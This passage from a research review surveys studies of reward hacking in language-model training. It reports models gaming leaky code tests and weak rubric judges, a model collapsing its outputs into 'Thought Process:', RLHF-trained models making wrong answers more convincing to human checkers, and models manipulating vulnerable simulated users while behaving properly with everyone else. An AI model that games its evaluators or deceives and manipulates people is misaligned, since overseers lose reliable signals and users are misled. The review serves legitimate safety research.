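Researchers deliberately introduced all the faults discussed so far, except those of Plesner and colleagues' AI judges. Ordinary test suites have gaps that nobody designed, which let the same wrong program pass every time it appears. Zhang, of Beijing Jiaotong University, tested what happens when a model trains against such suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026). Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

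The trial compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, each trained on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. One trained against the original tests, about three per problem, and the other against a hardened set of roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version five times. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 new problems using hardened tests.

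On new problems, the version trained on hardened tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But during training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the hardened ones. The weak tests therefore made the model look considerably better than it was on the training problems, without measurably harming its performance on new ones.

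About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the hardened ones. Some of these programs were correct and failed because the hardened tests were faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases and concluded that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the hardened tests. In two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%. Unlike the main comparison, this part of the study was exploratory.

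The model didn't seem to learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Judged by the hardened tests, 14.5% of accepted programs were wrong in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes. In the largest persistent blind spot, all 55 truly wrong programs differed, so the model hadn't settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that the tests mostly selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

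Zhang then ran two of the three models for 800 steps and again found no increase in the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The experiment was sensitive enough for this result to be meaningful for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama 3.2 it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more than half the time.

Even if the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays steady, escaped errors can rise both per attempt and as a share of all errors. Suppose the tests accept 58% of programs early on and 63% later, and 15% of accepted programs are wrong throughout. Escaped errors then rise from 8.7 to about 9.5 per 100 attempts. If all the rejected programs are wrong, escaped errors also rise from 17% to 20% of all errors. In the longer Llama runs, one estimate found a small rise in escaped errors per attempt, of about 0.16 points per 100 steps, while another was consistent with no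 change. The trial is therefore good evidence against runaway exploitation but weaker evidence against a slow increase.

Neither version learned much, either. Both gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and about 1.7 on HumanEval+, the other set of new problems. The trial can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a substantial part of those gains. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen model trained on those tests improved 1.6 points less than the other version. But the difference was reversed in DeepSeek-Coder, so it may not be real.

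The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short problems. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. On SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden tests grew with program size, and MBPP programs are far smaller than any in SpecBench. Models this small may also be unable to find exploits that a stronger model would find quickly.

Zhang could at least predict where the errors would occur. Before training, Zhang took 16 sample programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the hardened ones. The counts closely matched the later pattern of falsely rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that an initial error rate doesn't predict how much damage training will do, because a developer can find the weak tests in advance without knowing whether a model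 will learn to exploit them.

### Which kind of mistake do real evaluators make?

Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) reviewed 58 studies of evaluator errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, as in the experiments by Rad and Plesner. False positives that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, as in the arithmetic experiments. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit either have limited effects, as in Zhang's trial, or gradually reduce accuracy.

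Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This distinction resolves much of the apparent disagreement, but it's easier to apply after training than before. In Zhang's trial, small models didn't exploit the MBPP tests within 800 steps, but that doesn't show that no model could.

Random errors aren't always harmless either. In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% without any flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although *J* was still 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning at that value.

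Some evaluators have exploitable blind spots without anyone adding them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge that readily gave credit for the opening words of an argument, until 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 out of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Checkers that compare an answer with a known solution usually make the safer error of rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, whereas AI judges tend to accept wrong answers.

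Real evaluators may also get worse as models get better, much as *J* fell in the three-type example. In one study, an AI checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison didn't involve training against the checker, so it shows only that stronger models' mistakes were harder for the checker to spot.

All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a member of the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results rest on a single run. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the theory of random errors has no equivalent for exploitable errors under the usual training method, which compares attempts within a group. Moya and colleagues supply part of the missing theory, but only for a simplified form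 of training that doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation.

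## Whether feedback training raises accuracy on net

Critics of the claim can also cite test scores. When developers test a model before and after feedback training, it usually gets more answers right afterward. The critics argue that if training mostly taught models to hide their mistakes, approval would rise without accuracy improving. They conclude that training must be removing errors.

Early results from OpenAI gave some support to the view that feedback training raises accuracy. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and preferences. On tasks that required it to use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 were more mixed. Feedback training greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model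 repeats common misconceptions, but barely changed its average on a set of exams (73.7% before, 74.0% after). It also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

### Training for factual accuracy

Training can make a model less factual if it rewards something other than factuality. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that don't reason at length before answering. On questions that need long answers, the reasoning models' hallucination rates were 10 and 13 points higher on average. The researchers suspect this is because developers had trained the reasoning models mainly on maths and code.

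The researchers then trained a model with a reward for factual precision, detail and relevance. Its hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks, and its answers contained 23% more true statements. The reward needed all three parts because models trained on simpler versions learned to score well without answering well. One early model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, said he was an immigration attorney and then gave correct facts about immigration law rather than about him.

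The researchers trained the model against a faster version of VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, then used the original version for the final scores. They call this partial evidence that the model hadn't merely learned to score well on one checker. The evidence can only be partial because a false claim that both versions miss would count as true in both training and testing.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative experiment, in which the same model, Qwen3-8B, was trained against three evaluators. The first was an AI judge of overall quality. The second, VeriScore, measured the share of claims that web evidence supported. The third, the researchers' own, gave an answer a 1 if nothing in it contradicted the documents the evaluator retrieved, and a 0 otherwise.

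| Evaluator used in training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| AI judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Check for contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% |

Only training against evaluators that looked things up made the model much more accurate. Training against the AI judge made long answers slightly less accurate, perhaps because the judge gave more weight to detail than to truth. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

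Some of the best support for the objection comes from training with a contradiction check, which let an invented detail pass as long as no retrieved document contradicted it. The final test for long answers was stricter. It checked whether evidence supported each claim, so it could catch some of the errors that the training check missed. In biographies, the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training, 8.6 after), while the number of other claims fell from about 21 to 5. The researchers didn't report how many of the remaining false claims the training check would have missed, but hidden errors can't have increased much because so few errors remained.

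The model had learned to leave out what it didn't know, but it hadn't learned new facts. When the researchers made it guess on a set of factual questions, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training. Leaving things out is valuable but can go too far. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, training produced answers so short and uninformative that they had little room for mistakes.

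Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this trade-off in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded only answers with no unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the answers covered less of what the questions called for. When they rewarded only coverage of a checklist, the share of fully supported answers fell to 10%. A mixed reward improved coverage and raised the share of fully supported answers, but only to 27%.

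Length explains part of this. Answers averaged 16 factual claims before training, about 12 after training for support and 36 after training for coverage. The share of claims that were supported changed much less than the share of answers that were fully supported. A reader who relies on a whole answer is therefore more likely to encounter a mistake in a longer one, even if each claim is about as reliable as before.

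### Do trained models mislead people?

The best-known evidence against the objection comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing to people, not just to a reward model.

One task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A model based on Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and another used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. In the other task, programming, a model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

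Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Change |
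|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false positives rose by about 60% on both tasks.

The share of outputs people approved also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although true accuracy barely changed. In the reading experiment with the general reward model, about half the answers were wrong both before and after training. If the false-positive rates in the table applied to all the wrong answers, people accepted about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and about 35 after. So this experiment supports the rate claim as well as the composition claim.

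The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. But those programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the bug. The trained model's version passed only 26.8% of the suite but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

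Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to be misleading because of the flawed rewards, not because of feedback training in general.

### A reading test without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025).

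During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 could process 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full stories, it judged that 86% to 89% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story.

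In most cases, then, the model could only guess the answer and the reward model couldn't check it. Such a reward model can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so its Youden's index should be close to zero, but it can still give higher scores to arguments that sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

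They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and true accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (The training curve for the repaired version starts at 36% and ends at 70%.)

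This seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary feedback training, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming training. Their tight academic budget limited them to one run at a time, and each run took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors.

The code for the programming experiments had problems too. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

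Their results also leave the cause unclear. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't return. The missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly but didn't reproduce the pattern on its own.

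The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and no experiment separated their effects. So the critics overstate their case when they write that the original reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information. Their better point is that the result is fragile if either change can remove it.

It is also narrow to define the problem as reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues asked whether people accept a larger share of the wrong answers, which can happen even as accuracy rises. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those answers were.

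If people accepted the repaired model's wrong answers at the rates in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, they would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 20 after. The rate claim would be false, because people would accept fewer wrong answers overall, but the composition claim would still be true, because they would accept a larger share of the wrong answers the model gave.

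### What the two sides still dispute

In a reply published with the first version of the critique, the original researchers said that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They had withheld the story to imitate limited supervision, since a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They still consider the deception unintended because they hadn't prompted the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

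The critics respond that the paper never mentioned withholding the story. The earlier work that inspired this design also gave its judges help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second AI arguing the other side. The original paper describes its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline", so a reader would be unlikely to guess that the model usually lacked the information it needed.

The critics have the stronger argument. But the human results don't depend on the dispute about the pipeline, because the human evaluators had the passage. A model that had learned to score well with a reward model that had no access to the passage also became more convincing to people who could check it. The study therefore shows that this kind of persuasiveness can carry over to human readers, but not how often normal training produces it.

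Both sides accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues consider this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems that learned from user feedback. They have doubts about feedback from paid annotators and about how strongly the incentive affects models in practice.

### Annotators and users

A developer can give annotators instructions, reference material and time, but users rate conversations about their own problems and may reward an answer because it is pleasant to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly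 with everyone else.

Consistently bad answers to vulnerable users would barely change an average score. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect to see about two with such users, so overall accuracy could still look excellent. But the users were simulated, and the experiment was meant to find out what can happen when models can game the feedback, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among real users.

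*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that an answer's assertiveness affects how many factual errors annotators think it contains, and that their overall preferences give too little weight to factual accuracy. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict between satisfaction and honesty. After feedback training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

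The two kinds of feedback can be hard to separate in practice. The general reward model in the reading experiment was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where anonymous users compare responses to their own questions. A developer who trains on these comparisons is using user feedback, even without training the model directly on thumbs-up ratings.

### Better scores from a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) avoids many of these problems by comparing evaluators directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge graded each answer against a rubric, and only the judge varied. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

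Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so they probably undercounted the errors.

| Training judge | Field | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
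| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages cover only new credits, so they could rise just because the model was running out of real improvements. If it gained 61 sound credits and 39 wrong ones early on, and later gained 21 sound ones and 39 wrong ones, the wrong share would rise from 39% to 65% even though the number of new wrong credits stayed the same. But this isn't the whole explanation, because the weak judge's scores rose much faster than the panel's, so wrong credits must have been accumulating.

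The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion one, but in all three the share of new medical credits that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that greater ability alone makes a model exploit its evaluator less.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. Of the 53,447 credits the judges gave wrongly, 36% were full credit for partly meeting a criterion, 35% were for something the answer only implied or left out, and 29% were for something related but not quite right. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The model apparently didn't need new ways to earn undeserved credit, because the old ones kept working. A developer could at least look for these mistakes. However, an AI model sorted them, and may have made them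 look more uniform than they were.

The model still improved on HealthBench, an outside test that grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. Training with the weak judge raised its score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277. The paper reports this drop as a quarter of the gain, though its scores imply about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316.

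Even after training against the badly exploited judge, the model scored about 29% higher than when it started. In that sense training worked, but the model also learned to collect more credit it didn't deserve, and it would have been better if training had stopped halfway. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would miss both problems.

The weak judge's scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write an answer, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. The difference shrank while the model was really learning to meet the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

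### Better judging of an incomplete rubric

The strong judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubric left things out. A panel of three models compared answers from a model trained on medical questions with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

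Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what went wrong.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. This favored longer answers. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

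The drop in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the model's claims were false. The judges' instructions based the rating on the number of errors in an answer, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score worse. On a given question, answers that met more of the rubric's criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion hardly changed. The number of errors still matters to a patient who reads the whole answer.

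HealthBench and the judges without a rubric therefore disagree about whether the same training improved the model. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward what an answer includes, though less heavily, so it may favor long answers for the same reason. The judges without a rubric may put too much weight on brevity. Each setup had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

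### What a higher score leaves open

An evaluator scores the errors it misses as successes. If Wen and colleagues had measured accuracy by human approval, they would have reported a gain of 6 to 14 points where there was almost none. Likewise, the weak tests in Zhang's preregistered trial made a model look much better than it was.

The final scorer must therefore be able to catch errors that the training evaluator accepts. A more capable scorer helps, but giving the scorer different information may help more. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had the whole passage and no time limit, and the factuality researchers checked claims against retrieved documents. The strong and weak rubric judges made the same kinds of mistake, so a third judge of that type might well share them. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their panel, which agreed with medical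 and science experts about as well as the strong training judge did.

Even a perfect scorer wouldn't settle the composition claim, because accuracy doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors the training evaluator would have accepted. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the evaluator could catch all ten of the errors left in 100 answers, or none of them. No gain short of perfect accuracy can rule out the composition claim by itself, although a large enough one can refute the rate claim.

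To learn more, researchers have to score the same outputs with both the training evaluator and a better one. The rubric study did this at every checkpoint. With the weak judge, the number of unmet criteria fell, but the number the judge wrongly credited rose. Both the composition claim and the rate claim therefore held, even as the model's HealthBench score improved. With the strong judge, the two evaluators' scores stayed close, and the remaining damage came from faults that the rubric barely penalized.

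## Whether evaluators and tools keep pace

In nearly all the training experiments, the evaluator stayed the same while the model changed. Critics of the claim reply that real evaluators improve too. A model that writes better code can also review code better, and people can use it to search old work for mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. Each mistake somebody finds can become a new test or training example, so the evaluator can catch similar errors later.

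### How a late discovery becomes a test

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that people found and fixed fairly quickly after it had passed tests and a review. A contributor to Pytest, a testing tool for Python, changed how it recognizes a virtual environment, which is a folder holding a project's installed packages. The new code looked for a marker file that environments made with conda, a package manager, didn't have. Within 23 days, users had reported that Pytest was picking up test files from installed packages. A second change fixed the problem two days later.

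A good bug fix includes a test that fails as soon as a later change repeats the mistake. Developers of AI models can similarly add a model's failure to the tests or rubrics that score its training, but the model benefits only when they next train it.

How soon this process starts depends on how common the error is. Suppose an evaluator misses every error of one kind, and each of these errors has the same small chance of surfacing each day, so that it takes 500 days on average. If the model makes *r* of these errors a day, the expected number that have surfaced after *T* days is *r*(*T* − 500(1 − exp(−*T*/500))). The table shows when that number reaches one.

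| Errors of this kind | Days until one should have surfaced | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 10 | 100 |
| 1 every 10 days | 103 | 10 |
| 1 every 1,000 days | 1,474 | 1 or 2 |

When a model repeats an error often, the first instance comes to light in about ten days, even though the average instance takes 500. The evaluator can catch new instances from then on, though someone still has to find and correct the other 99 already made. The objection is therefore strong for frequent errors. It is weaker for rare errors, which take years to come to light, and a model may make a great many different ones.

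Even a test written quickly after an error surfaces would do little to help if that single error does the damage, as with the flawed safety assessment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. A test also comes too late if the work changes before the errors surface. When developers replace a model every few months and give its successor different tasks, a test that arrives after four years may check for a mistake that models no longer make.

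### What AI finds in old code

Better tools could find errors before users run into them. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this on the code of 20 open-source projects as it stood on January 1, 2025. They identified 2,457 bugs already in that code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, then had ten AI models search that code for bugs.

When the researchers simply told a model to audit a whole project, it reported a handful of problems and found under 1% of the known bugs. The models did much better when they divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session for each. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the bugs for $1,185. A cheaper model found 17.3% for $131.

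More than nine in ten reports matched none of the bugs maintainers had fixed, but most weren't false alarms. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each fault on a real input, confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports. The researchers also graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports that both could decide.

Many of the bugs the models found were subtle. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons accounted for 18.5% of the models' reports but only 9.9% of maintainers' fixes, and such errors can make a result slightly wrong without causing a crash. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. This is good evidence for the objection, because AI found real errors that ordinary use would have exposed slowly, if at all.

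Maintainers may, however, know about a bug and leave it unfixed because other work matters more. But the researchers point out that the unfixed bugs differ from the fixed ones, whereas the two should be similar if maintainers merely lacked time.

The models also missed about four-fifths of the bugs that maintainers did fix. The fixed bugs more often involved a supported type of input that the code failed to handle (18% of fixes against 7.7% of the models' reports). They also more often appeared only in a particular environment or needed a person to look at the output. Users find such errors by using the software, while the models mostly read the code. For now, an AI search seems to add to what users find without replacing much of it.

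### Finding is harder than fixing

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which AI agents were given 100 projects containing 4,068 known bugs and told to find and fix as many as they could, with no hints. The best agent, again running GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%.

On 20 of the projects, the researchers tried giving the agents different amounts of help. Sol's results show what was missing.

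| Help given to the agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Names of the files that need changes | 11.0% |
| The exact lines that need changes | 19.2% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% |

A bug report helped the agents far more than knowing exactly where to look. They could usually repair a fault once somebody had described what was going wrong, but they seldom recognized it on their own. The researchers had kept only bugs that a reader could identify from the project's own files, without a user's report. In a check of 50 bugs, at least three of four human reviewers agreed with that judgment for 98% of them.

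The 4.7% probably understates what current models can do, since each agent had to cover an entire project in one session. Paina and colleagues found about ten times as many bugs when they split the work. Size mattered here too, with Sol fixing 13.4% of the bugs in projects under 100,000 lines but only 1.2% in those over 500,000. Repetition helped a little. On the five projects with the most bugs, a cheaper model went from 1.6% to 3.5% after ten successive runs, each starting from the previous run's code.

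When the agents received the code, the faulty lines had already gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the maintainers' fix was another 293 days away. These figures overrepresent long-lived bugs, because Lieret and colleagues chose a point in each project's history when many bugs were present at once. A good enough reviewer could in principle have eliminated most of that delay, but the agents in this test would have done so for about one bug in twenty.

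### Who operates the tool

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He closed the project's bug bounty program after six years because worthless AI-written reports were overwhelming the maintainers, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). Yet he also told a conference in 2026 that skilled people using AI were finding deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found.

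Both effects change how long errors stay hidden. A skilled researcher with an AI tool finds some serious flaws sooner, but a hundred careless users with the same tool take up the time maintainers need to deal with those flaws.

AI can also correct the evaluator. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. An answer key can improve this way because a disagreement gives people a reason to check it. If the model and the key share a mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

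### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

If errors are getting harder to spot, an evaluator has to improve just to stay as accurate. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without seeing reference answers.

Judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the model that wrote them was stronger. In the example mentioned earlier, which comes from this study, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subjects.

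The researchers attribute this to surface errors. Weak models contradict themselves, which makes their solutions easy for a judge to reject. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another AI model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

In this example, the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 32% to 83%. Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one while keeping the same judge would therefore reduce escaped errors only if total errors fell by more than about 61%. That is a large improvement, but not an implausible one between models of such different ability.

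Evaluators can therefore lose ground even when no model has trained against them.

### An evaluator can improve and still fall behind

Whether evaluators keep pace depends on how well the current evaluator judges the current model. The numbers below are invented examples of the share of wrong outputs each evaluator rejects.

| | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 70% | 40% |
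| New evaluator | 90% | 60% |

The new evaluator catches 20 percentage points more errors than the old one on either model's work. Yet a company that upgraded both the model and the evaluator would go from catching 70% of errors to catching 60%. Someone who tested the new evaluator only on the old model's errors would expect 90%, and someone who tested only the old evaluator on the new model's errors would expect 40%, so both would misjudge the rate in use.

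In this example, the composition claim is true from one generation to the next, because the share of errors that escape rises from 30% to 40%. The rate claim also depends on accuracy. If the old model is wrong on 20% of tasks and the new one on 10%, escaped errors fall from 6% of tasks to 4%, so the rate claim is false.

Zhou and colleagues come close to testing this by pairing weak and strong judges with weak and strong models. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve the problems. On hard maths problems, it soon leveled off at around 65%, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. When strong models had written the solutions, filtering them with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with a 7-billion-parameter model.

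So better judges helped in the middle of the range, but not where the problems were hard or the solver was strong. The study is now old, and its main results come from judges that didn't reason at great length, although reasoning models showed the same decline. Current judges may do better, but they also have to catch the mistakes of current models.

### When a model reviews its own code

Self-review is a convenient test of whether reviewing keeps up with writing, because the reviewer and the author are equally capable. Patel and colleagues collected 212 real software changes that had each introduced a defect, which developers fixed a median of 88 days later. They gave AI agents the original tasks without mentioning the defects. They then used one set of tests to check whether an agent had done the task, and another to check whether it had avoided the defect.

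On average, 11 models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, they fixed it 91.2% of the time, so the difficulty was in noticing it, as with the bugs in old code.

In one task, an agent had to change the order of two steps in a library. Users of the library often supplied a Python generator, a source of values that a program can read only once. The new order made the library read the generator twice, and it got no values the second time. All 11 models made this error, although the eventual fix took a single line.

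None of this shows that the models are worse than people. The researchers chose only tasks on which a human developer had introduced the defect and human reviewers had missed it, so the original developers would score zero on the same measure.

Patel and colleagues then tried two simple remedies. In one, they told the agent at the start to think about unstated edge cases. In the other, they had it review and repair its finished work with its built-in review command. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for Claude Opus 5.

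| Method | Failed the task's tests | Passed, but had the later defect | Passed without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 47 | 113 | 52 |
| Told to consider edge cases | 52 | 91 | 69 |
| Reviewed its own work | 67 | 69 | 76 |
| Both | 75 | 61 | 76 |

Self-review cut the number of hidden defects from 113 to 69. According to the paper's introduction, code review tools cannot raise the share of fully correct solutions, but in the paper's results that share rose for all three models that used the tools, and it rose substantially for Opus 5.

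Self-review also broke 20 more tasks than it repaired. In one case, Opus 5 anticipated the defect when told to think ahead, but made further changes that caused the original tests to fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol, self-review reduced hidden defects from 140 to 97, while visible failures rose from 33 to 64. That can be a reasonable trade for someone worried about late discovery, because a failed test shows up at once. But self-review takes extra work, and a company that judges agents by how many tasks they pass would have a reason to turn it off.

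The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gained much less from reviewing its work. Telling it to consider edge cases reduced the number of tasks it completed without the defect from 36 to 29.

### Reviewers that miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent, but still 30% when they always miss the same errors.

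AI reviewers fall between these extremes. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same code and compared the results with other models'. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when all nine runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none had. If the models had chosen bugs at random within each category, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

Some of this overlap must arise because certain bugs are easier to find. Shared training could explain the rest, but the data can't separate the two causes. Either way, a company that adds a second AI reviewer gets less protection than the two reviewers' separate scores suggest.

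Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, looked for errors that several models would all miss. Four AI reviewers examined five short functions, five times each. Every function broke a specialist rule that the code did not state. All four reviewers missed the bug in one function every time. That bug let a medical code for the external cause of an injury stand as the main diagnosis, which medical coding guidelines forbid.

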